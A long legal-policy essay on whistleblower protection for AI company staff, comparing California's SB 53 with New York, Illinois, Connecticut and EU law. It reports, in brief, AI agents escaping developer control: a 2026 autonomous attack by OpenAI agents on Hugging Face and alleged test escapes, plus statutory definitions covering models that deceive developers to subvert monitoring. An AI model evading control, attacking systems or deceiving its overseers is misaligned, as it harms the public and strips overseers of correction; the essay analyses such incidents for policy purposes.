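A catastrophic risk, in the definition reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster in which a developer's model plays a material part. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. All of this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

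- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the last exclusion, noting that atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but still damaged people's health. The exclusion could matter because the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

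The law defines a critical safety incident separately, as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

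This second list of incidents determines which events the company must report to the state and which employees count as covered. Under the text of section 1107.1 published by FindLaw, a covered employee may report a danger before anyone has suffered harm. Critics have sometimes mistaken the list of incidents for the list of things an employee may report. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that protection mostly requires someone to have suffered harm already, and Luskin objected that employees should be able to raise concerns before they result in such dramatic events.

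Section 1107.1 also bans contracts and policies that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, though the ban doesn't apply to an agreement that only forbids public criticism. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights by posting notices in the workplace or by writing to them at least once a year.

The law's choice of who can receive reports has caused some confusion. Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The second question matters more, because in the federal bill's easiest case the engineer goes to a member of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' own incident reports but is not on the list of recipients for employees' reports of danger. An employee may still report a violation of law to the office under section 1102.5.

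### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for anonymously reporting dangers from catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

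The quarterly rule is probably the most useful part, because a manager who wants to suppress a warning knows that the board should see it within three months. The monthly updates help the employee judge whether to go to the Attorney General. To send them without learning the employee's name, the company needs something like an anonymous mailbox.

Reports may not stay anonymous, however. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. The law also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could let its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, run the channel.

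It is also unclear whether employees outside the covered group will have access to the reporting channel, since companies don't have to give it to them. The institute argues that section 1102.5 would protect these employees if they did use the channel to report a violation, because the people who receive such reports have authority to investigate.

### Who is a covered employee?

It is unclear how many employees section 1107.1 covers, and the Institute for Law & AI sets out a broad reading and a narrow one. On the broad reading, a substantial share of a company's staff could qualify, because one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to model weights that causes loss of property, and everyone who works on information security has some responsibility for preventing that. On the narrow reading, only the safety team would qualify, or only those members who work on catastrophic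 risks. The institute thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but that courts may have to decide.

The broad reading seems better because the definition covers people who manage or address a risk as well as those who assess it, and a security engineer plainly addresses the risk of theft. But a training engineer who notices by chance that a model behaves deceptively has no such responsibility on either reading. If she tells a covered colleague and her manager fires her for it, section 1107.1 doesn't protect her. She would need to show that she was reporting a violation of law.

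The uncertainty is a problem even for employees whom a court would eventually find covered, because they have to decide whether to report before it rules. Companies could remove much of the doubt by telling each employee whether they regard her as covered. They already have to identify covered employees to give them the required notice.

Contractors are in a worse position, because both sections of the Labor Code protect only employees. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and companies rely on them to test models for dangerous behaviour. But someone whose contract calls them a contractor may still legally be an employee, because California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, with exceptions for some kinds of business and professional services. A tester who has worked full time for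 one developer for two years would have a decent argument for being an employee. Greenberg Traurig takes this possibility seriously enough to suggest, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, that developers make sure their contractors and service providers adopt compliant practices too.

An employee of an independent evaluation organisation has no such argument against the developer, because the developer isn't her employer. The legislature dropped protection for these organisations late in the process, and Ganz and Koch point out that a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them from warning its board, a regulator or the public. This exclusion is hard to defend on the grounds Gandhi gave. Outside evaluators are few, they know the subject, and the law could have limited their reports to the same confidential recipients as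 everyone else's.

### Fifty people in a single incident

The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries unprecedented and worries that it will deter people from reporting. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball". Rosenberg's claim goes too far, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof that more than 50 people would die.

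But the law doesn't say how likely the harm must be before the risk is "material". A model certain to kill 40 people in an accident falls below the threshold, while one with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 10,000 may be above it, if a court considers that chance material. Few engineers could make such an estimate confidently enough to risk their jobs on it.

The threshold matters more for some dangers than for others. The tester who finds that a model gives strong help with a nerve agent can meet it easily, since a successful attack could injure hundreds of people at once. A warning about cyberattacks qualifies less easily. If a criminal directs the model to attack a hospital network, the attack has human oversight and falls outside the second category, however many people it harms. Even if the model acts alone, the employee has to foresee mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

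Harms that build up person by person almost never qualify. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the site OnLabor, gives the example of an employee who discovers early that a chatbot creates emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. Even if hundreds of users suffered serious harm, it would happen at different times and through different conversations, so there would be no single incident. The chatbot would also have done none of the three things on the law's list. Gantt thinks the federal bill's danger standard would cover the employee's report.

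A rule that counted the total harm from one model, across any number of incidents, would still exclude vague fears. The single-incident rule also confines the law to sudden disasters. Supporters can reasonably say that this was SB 53's purpose, but it's still an odd limit on what a safety employee may tell the Attorney General in confidence.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much can fall below these thresholds. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first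 rogue AI hacks*. Wiener responded that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

Suppose a covered employee had warned the Attorney General a month earlier that the test environment could not contain the agents. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic risks, so she would have had to show reasonable cause to foresee at least a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 casualties. The actual damage seems to have been far smaller, but a court should judge her by what she could have foreseen at the time. A large group of capable hacking agents loose on the internet might well have done much more damage, so she would have had a good case, though she could still have lost.

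In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Xinhua describes claims of public nuisance and claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators that agents had slipped out of its control in tests over 80 times, though it had made only 27 of these cases public.

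The suit could help whistleblowers. If testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards breaks the Unfair Competition Law, an employee who reports such tests is reporting a violation of state law, and Section 1102.5 would protect her regardless of her job or how many people were at risk. The court has not ruled, but an employee who reports such tests now can say that the state's attorney general shares her view of the law, which should help her show she had reasonable cause to believe the tests were illegal.

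### Honest but unreasonable reports

A covered employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes her.

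A junior analyst might misread a log and report in good faith that a model has tried to copy itself to an outside server, when an experienced colleague would have recognised a routine backup. If only a dozen people can see the log, her manager might guess who wrote the report and fire her. She would lose a retaliation suit if the court decided that a person with her knowledge had no reasonable cause for alarm.

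Protecting every good-faith report made through the internal channel would fix this with little downside. The report gives no secrets to outsiders, and the company can quickly correct any mistake in it. An employee who expected to lose her job might file a flimsy report first, but she would still have to convince a court that she had believed it. The legislature presumably wanted a low bar for internal reports so that companies would hear about problems early, and a higher bar gives employees less reason to use the channel.

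### Confidential reports need competent readers

The argument for confidential channels depends on officials understanding the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people answered, and people who respond to a whistleblower group are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the survey is weak evidence about employees in general.

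The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, yet the legislature wrote the danger provision for those cases. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. One expert would help, but checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes a team, secure computers and access to the model.

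### Which companies the law covers

Companies seldom publish how much computing they used to train a model, so outsiders have to guess which of them are frontier developers. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. Others assumed the law covered more companies. CalMatters (2025) described it as protecting safety staff at companies like Google and OpenAI, and the San Francisco Public Press included Anthropic.

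The institute's list is almost certainly out of date. Google and Anthropic now sell models that compete with OpenAI's best, so both have very likely passed the computing threshold, and both have far more than $500 million in revenue. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and the revenue test counts affiliates, so it is probably large as well. California does not appear to have published an official list. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

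Only section 1102.5 protects employees of smaller developers, and they have fewer violations to report under it. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need further legislation.

The law requires large developers to have an internal channel but not to publish how it works. OpenAI has published its policy anyway, and it includes an anonymous reporting line. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of a European code of practice, which covers whistleblower protection. A signature is weaker evidence than a published policy, since an employee can't learn from it who will read her report or how the company will hide her name.

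As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a covered employee making a report under section 1107.1 or of officials enforcing it. Two disputes might lead to a first test. A former xAI engineer in California sued in June, claiming the company fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Three people whom OpenAI fired say it punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information, according to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

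No reports are publicly known so far, but employees may have made some, since a working confidential channel keeps them from becoming public. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

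## The case for one law for all workers: New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53's main difficulties come from its definitions, and a legislature could avoid most of them by protecting all workers under one law, as New York and Illinois have done. Each state's general whistleblower statute applies to employers of any size and protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. A court applying either statute does not have to decide how much computing power the company used, whether the employee had safety duties, or whether more than 50 people might die in a single incident.

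In criticising a draft of SB 53, LawAI gave the example of a company whose tests show that its model, after a little manipulation, gives extremely effective advice on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The enacted law has the same gap as the draft, because it lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An employee could foresee hundreds of deaths and still have no protection under section 1107.1. SB 53 also does not cover the chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes in one user after another. A report about either model could meet a general danger standard if the employee described the danger concretely.

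General laws are also less affected by changes in technology. An early version of New York's law on frontier developers covered "distilled" models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. The final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Under a general whistleblower law, that exclusion wouldn't affect an employee who finds that a distilled model has inherited a dangerous ability. Federal law would also be less likely to preempt her protection, since Obernolte and Trahan's draft exempts general state laws.

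### The danger standards in New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing, or threatening to disclose, an activity that she reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*).

The "or" dates from amendments that took effect in 2022. Before then, the section protected only current employees who disclosed an actual violation of law that also posed such a danger, according to JD Supra. An employee who reported a danger that no law prohibited had no claim, and neither did one who was reasonably mistaken about the law.

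The section now covers former employees, and individual contractors who are not employers themselves. An employee may report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes courts, regulators, police forces, and members of Congress and their staff. The section also protects employees who object to the dangerous activity or refuse to take part in it, so an engineer could decline to help release a model.

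Section 740 applies whether or not the report was part of the employee's job. This matters for safety testers, who are paid to find dangers. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, warn that if a statute doesn't address this, a company can argue that the tester was only doing her job and made no protected disclosure.

New York imposes a condition that SB 53 and the federal bill don't. Before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if a minor is in danger, if anyone is at risk of physical harm, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knows and won't act. The condition gives companies a chance to fix problems before outsiders learn their secrets, but it also means that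 the employee's boss learns who she is before any official hears of the danger. In practice, a tester's manager will usually have seen her results already, so she will often satisfy the condition or fall within an exception.

Illinois requires less of the employee. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, a section of the state's Whistleblower Act, requires only a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity breaks state or federal law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. A junior analyst who mistakes a routine backup for a model copying itself would probably lose under SB 53 if her mistake was unreasonable. In Illinois she needs to have sincerely believed what she reported, although a court may doubt her sincerity if the mistake was absurd.

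This standard dates from January 2025, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* replaced an older test of reasonable cause and added protection for reports of danger and for reports made inside the company. The act treats a contractor as an employee unless she is free from the company's control, works outside its usual business or away from all its premises, and has an independently established trade or business. A contractor who tests models at the company's office under its managers' direction therefore counts as an employee, but a freelance tester who works from home for several clients may not.

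The Illinois definition of retaliation includes action outside employment that would dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. Excluding someone from a share sale seems to fit. The employer has a defence only if it acted "solely" on other grounds, and New York's statute doesn't contain that word. But the Illinois law is narrower about who outside the company can receive a protected report. It covers reports to a "government or law enforcement agency", and it isn't clear that a single member of Congress is one.

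In both states, the statute protects workers only when they report on their own employer's practices. It therefore doesn't cover an outside evaluator, such as an employee of a testing organisation, who warns the government about a developer's model, because the developer is her employer's client.

### Why New York's AI law has no whistleblower clause

New York's legislature chose not to add AI rules to section 740. The RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, originally contained a whistleblower section. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes the section as it stood in May 2025. It would have barred large developers from retaliating against employees who told the company or the state attorney general about a "substantial risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or injuries, or $1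 billion in damage. It would also have barred companies from preventing such reports, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.

An amendment removed the whistleblower section before Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the bill in December 2025. According to MultiState, Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the bill, explained that the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026) lists the absence of whistleblower protections among the law's notable differences from SB 53.

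Bores was mostly right. Section 740 applies to more employers and more kinds of harm than the deleted clause, and it doesn't require anyone to foresee 100 casualties. From January, the RAISE Act will also make it illegal for a developer to ignore its own published safety framework or fail to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and section 740 will protect an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is either violation.

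The deleted clause, however, would have let employees go to the attorney general without approaching a supervisor first. It would also have barred companies from preventing reports, whereas section 740 has no rule against contracts that do so. That ban was probably the part most worth keeping, given OpenAI's exit agreements.

### What general laws leave out

General whistleblower laws protect reports to almost any official but don't direct employees to one who understands AI. Under section 740, for example, an employee can keep her protection if she takes evidence about nerve agents to a county sheriff, even though the sheriff is unlikely to know what to do with it. LawAI, like Bullock and Arnold, wants lawmakers to designate an office or a hotline to receive reports. Federal statutes on rail and road transport already require agencies to set up a process for reporting security problems.

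New York may get a suitable recipient for employees' reports anyway. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' risk assessments and incident reports. The office may also review incident reports from the public. It is part of a state agency and therefore a public body under section 740, so an employee could report to it with protection, although neither law was written for that purpose.

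LawAI argues that an employee might come forward after reading about a new AI law even if an older law already protected her. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have surveyed AI staff on whether they know of New York's section 740. The state requires employers to post a notice about it in "easily accessible and well-lighted places", but employees who work from home are unlikely to see it.

AI workers' pay is also unusual. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median engineer's total pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, and note that existing whistleblower statutes don't mention equity. This seems a smaller gap, because New York's courts can award lost wages, benefits "and other remuneration", and Illinois allows all relief necessary to make the employee whole. Naming equity in the law would still save employees from having to argue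 that these terms cover it.

The most serious limit is geographical. Most staff at the leading companies work in California, where the general statute, section 1102.5, has no danger standard. Ganz and Koch say only a few states have one. California could add one with a short amendment, which would protect a training engineer who notices by chance that a model is deceiving its developer.

### The states that legislated in 2026

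Illinois kept its general whistleblower law and added rules for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The whistleblower section in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 53, covering the same employees and using the same thresholds for catastrophic risk. But it expressly preserves the Whistleblower Act, so an employee who does not meet those thresholds can still use that law's looser standard.

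The new section is still useful because it covers matters the general law does not. It names the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general as recipients of reports, opens the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline to covered employees, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. It also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports.

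Two drafting details could cause trouble. The Act adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act protecting any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Unlike the main provisions on illegal or dangerous conduct, this sentence doesn't specify a recipient. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper, though a court might decide that the legislature meant the usual recipients. The Act also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30, and the whistleblower rules are in section 20. This looks like a clerical error, but until the legislature corrects it, someone could argue that the reports are open to the public.

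Connecticut passed a broader AI law on 27 May 2026, Hunton (2026) reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a frontier developer may not have a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish a whistleblower, as existing state law defines one. Nor may it have one that allows it to punish an employee responsible for catastrophic risks who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of such a risk. The wording is odd because a manager can fire someone without any rule or policy that allows it.

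An April version of the Connecticut bill would have required developers to do more after a report than California's SB 53 does. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a large developer would have to investigate each anonymous report and, if it confirmed the danger, act immediately to eliminate it, whereas SB 53 requires only updates. The maximum penalty in that version was $1,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a company with $500 million in revenue.

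Utah's HB 286, which included protection for employees who reported safety concerns, failed after winning unanimous support in committee. PYMNTS reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter dated 12 February 2026. BillTrack50 shows that on 6 March the House filed it among the bills that had not passed.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union adopted its general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, in 2019. Each member state must write the Directive's protections into national law, so a dismissed worker sues under, for example, French or Irish law. States may protect whistleblowers more than the Directive does, but not less.

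The EU directive covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and board members, as well as people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach while applying. The protection extends to anyone who helps the person reporting, and to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work. If a company punished an engineer for reporting a breach by firing her husband from its sales team, he would have a claim. Retaliation includes cancelling a contract for services, which a developer might do to punish an outside evaluator.

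The Directive is narrower about what people may report. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection, data protection and network security. It has no general provision for reporting danger. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them, and people may also report breaches that are very likely to happen. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns such a breach.

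Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a worker may report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, and the Directive encourages people to use it first but, unlike New York's rule, doesn't require them to. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, although an authority can take six months in justified cases. Ganz and Koch want American agencies to have deadlines too, because they think the main deterrent to reporting is the expectation that nobody will act.

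The Directive also protects an employee who goes public, but only in three circumstances. The first is that she reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time. The second is that she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The third is that reporting to an authority would probably bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt a similar rule, but Ganz and Koch advise against it because it has no American precedent.

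In court, the employee has to show that she made a protected report and later suffered harm. The court then presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had duly justified grounds. If a company fires an engineer two months after her report, she doesn't need to find an email connecting the two events, because the company has to produce evidence of its real reason, such as poor reviews from before the report.

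The Directive also avoids the doubt that the words "lawful act" create in the federal bill. A person who reveals a trade secret is not liable if she had reasonable grounds to believe that doing so was necessary to expose the breach, but she has no immunity for a crime she committed to obtain the secret.

The Directive does not provide rewards like the SEC's payments to people whose tips succeed, though member states may give whistleblowers financial assistance. An engineer who wins her case gets compensation for what she lost, after years in which she may have had no income from the industry.

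### Article 87 and the AI Office's reporting tool

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, and no later amendment appears to have changed that date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many duties for high-risk AI systems. The proposal would not change Article 87, but an employee cannot report a breach of a duty before that duty applies.

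That delay did not affect the duties that matter most for frontier companies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, was due to begin enforcement a year later, according to METR (2026). During that year, an employee who reported a breach had to argue that it also fell under an older field such as product safety.

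The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, before Article 87 took effect. It accepts encrypted, anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the office can send questions and updates without learning who sent the report. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so an employee who uses the tool keeps her protection.

Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the channel, suggested that American insiders might use it if they had no expert to report to at home. This is risky for someone employed in California. The channel may hide her name, but if her employer identifies and fires her, she would probably have to sue under California law, and section 1102.5 doesn't cover reports of breaches of foreign law.

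### The explosives report under each law

Suppose a staff engineer on the safety team and a contractor who works beside her both find that their company's model gives strong help with conventional explosives. They tell a supervisor, who does nothing, and the company releases the model without breaking any law. Both then report the danger to a government agency that the relevant law recognises, and the company dismisses them.

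| Law | Staff engineer | Contractor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Not protected | Not protected | Conventional explosives are not on the list of catastrophic risks, and the section covers only employees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably protected | Probably protected | The company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
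| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Protected | Protected if she works under the company's direction | A good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger is enough |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Protected | Protected unless she is an employer herself | They reasonably believed in the danger and told a supervisor first |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Not protected | Not protected | Both are covered as workers, but there is no breach of EU law to report |

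If the two work in San Francisco, no whistleblower statute now in force clearly protects them.

The European result depends heavily on the assumption that the company broke no law. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious threats to public safety, so releasing such a model with weak safeguards might be a breach. Both workers need only reasonable grounds to think so. The code of practice that the leading companies signed makes this less certain, because the four risks it singles out include chemical and biological weapons but not conventional explosives. National law can also protect workers where EU law does not. Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters, protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a law.

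## The case against strong protection: hiring, loyalty screening, secrecy and discipline

If the law protected the engineer and the contractor in the explosives case, their company could not legally dismiss them for reporting the danger, but it could change how it treats everyone else. In Rozenshtein, Bullock and Patja's *A Right to Warn* (2025), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein asked Charlie Bullock whether a company worried about whistleblowers might hire fewer people, screen recruits for loyalty, or share sensitive information with fewer staff. Some employees report dangers even without legal protection, so if fewer of them had that information, less might be disclosed overall.

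Rozenshtein raised these objections to test the federal bill, which he called much better than the status quo. He wished it also protected reports to newspapers. He said the objections came "off the top of my head", and he gave no example of a company that had reacted in any of these ways.

### A dismissal that may end in court

A law that gives employees a new ground to sue raises the expected cost of hiring an engineer, because the company may later want to dismiss her. The increase equals the chance that the company dismisses her, times the chance that she then brings a whistleblower claim, times the average cost of a claim. That cost includes legal fees and managers' time, so the company pays even when it wins.

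Suppose a company dismisses one in ten of the engineers it hires, one in twenty of those dismissed brings a claim, and a claim costs $1 million on average. The law then adds $5,000 to the expected cost of each hire. That is less than 1% of a year's pay at Anthropic's reported median of $557,000 for engineers, and would hardly affect a decision to hire. If half of the dismissed engineers brought claims, the added cost would be $50,000, or about 9% of a year's pay, which the company would notice.

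These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones at AI companies. The objection depends mainly on how many dismissed employees would bring a claim they could not have brought before, since some would have sued anyway, for example for discrimination.

High pay makes the added cost small relative to salary, but it also makes each case an employer loses more expensive. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, the federal bill would allow reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees. An engineer earning $557,000 a year who was out of work for two years could win more than $2.2 million in back pay alone, if equity counted as pay.

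Companies might respond to strong whistleblower protections by hiring fewer people, interviewing candidates for longer, or keeping a weak employee because a lawsuit would cost more than her poor work. They might also use more contractors, which SB 53 slightly encourages by leaving contractors out of its whistleblower rules. Economists have studied how employers respond to related laws in other industries, but no data supports Rozenshtein's objection about hiring at AI companies.

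### Reports filed to save a job

In a 1996 study of New York City's administration, Anechiarico and Jacobs raised the objection that some incompetent or resentful employees would use whistleblower claims to delay their dismissal, or just to make trouble for their managers. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider quote the passage and list several later authors who repeat the argument and its cases.

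Once an employee has made a report, any dismissal looks like possible retaliation. The company can keep her, pay her to leave, or dismiss her and risk a suit. The first two outcomes are better for her than an ordinary dismissal, so an employee who expects to be dismissed has an incentive to report. Laws that require a reasonable belief screen out absurd reports. But as Mechtenberg and colleagues explain, a claim often rests on complex inside information that a judge cannot easily check, so a report without merit may still look reasonable. Whistleblower laws also seldom punish employees for mistaken reports, because lawmakers don't want to deter honest reporting.

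AI companies seem more exposed to this than most employers. A weak engineer there could describe a frightening test result that even experts would disagree about how to interpret, while one at a bank would need to find something that looks like fraud.

The evidence for the objection is mostly anecdotal, and some of it is weaker than it sounds. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite a practitioner who told USA Today in 2004 that some whistleblowers raised issues "to gain personal protection for marginal performance", but who also said that the company found some merit in those issues. The public benefits from a true report even if the employee made it for selfish reasons.

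The number of failed cases also doesn't measure how many reports were weak. The US workplace safety agency dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but an employee can lose because she filed late or worked for a company the law doesn't cover. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence on weak claims, though none involved AI workers.

A company can reduce the risk by keeping good records. Fisher Phillips tells employers that one of the best defences is a thorough process showing that a dismissal was fair, consistent and justified. A company is in a much stronger position if a manager recorded an engineer's poor work in March and she filed her first report in June than if it praised her until the week she reported.

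Outsiders often cannot tell whether an employee was dismissed in retaliation or for misconduct. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees can almost never prove retaliation. But many people would also assume an employer was lying even if it really had dismissed someone for misconduct.

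### Ting's model of effort and discipline

Managers use the threat of discipline to get people to work, and protection can weaken that threat even if nobody sues. Ting (2008) studies this effect in *Whistleblowing*, using a mathematical model of a government agency.

The model has an employee, a manager and a politician. The employee decides how hard to work on a project, and her effort determines its quality. The manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline her. The employee and the politician want only good projects approved, but the manager may lean towards approving or rejecting projects. The employee can blow the whistle by revealing the project's quality to the politician, who can then overrule the manager.

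Suppose the manager leans towards approval. He can punish an employee for poor work if whistleblowers are unprotected, but with protection she might report the bad project herself and become hard to punish, so she has less reason to work hard. The politician learns about more of the bad projects, but there may be fewer good ones. Ting finds that the lost effort can outweigh the gain in information, in which case the politician's best policy may be to ban whistleblowing.

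If the manager leans towards rejection, protection is clearly beneficial. Such a manager would use discipline to discourage employees from working hard on projects he doesn't want, and protection stops him.

Either case could describe an AI company, depending on what counts as the project. If the project is a new model, the company usually wants to release it, so it resembles the manager who leans towards approval, which is the unfavourable case for protection. But if the project is a safety test, a manager who wants to launch on time may prefer that testers not search thoroughly for problems. Protecting the testers would then encourage effort, as in Ting's favourable case.

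Two other differences affect how well Ting's model applies to AI companies. Ting's politician can overrule the manager, but American officials often have no power to stop the release of an AI system, so they would gain less from a report than the politician does. On the other hand, a single dangerous release could do far more harm than a good one does good, which makes accurate information worth some lost effort. Ting's model shows that protection can backfire, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens or how much effort falls.

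*Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012) reaches a similar result in a related model, through a different mechanism. A division manager knows something that top management wants to hide, and top management may pay him to keep quiet. He receives this extra money when his division does badly, so he has less to lose from poor results and works less hard. This seems a better argument for banning payments for silence than for weakening protection.

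### Smaller circles and loyal recruits

Protection makes each employee more willing to report, but a company can respond by telling fewer employees. Suppose 100 people know about a danger and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 63%. If a new law doubles each person's chance to 2% and the company still tells 100 people, that rises to 87%. If the company tells only 50 people, it is about 64%, almost the same as before the law. If it tells only 20, the chance is 33%, much lower than before the law.

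The benefit of strong protection depends largely on how many people would report without it. Rozenshtein suggested that someone who believes AI may soon kill everyone will probably speak up with or without legal protection. Bullock agreed in theory, but said that in practice immediate concerns about comfort influence people's decisions surprisingly often.

Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers and found that they suffered retaliation in 57–67% of cases, yet only 13% reported anonymously. This confirms that some people report despite serious risks, but it cannot show how many stayed silent, because the study covers only people who spoke up.

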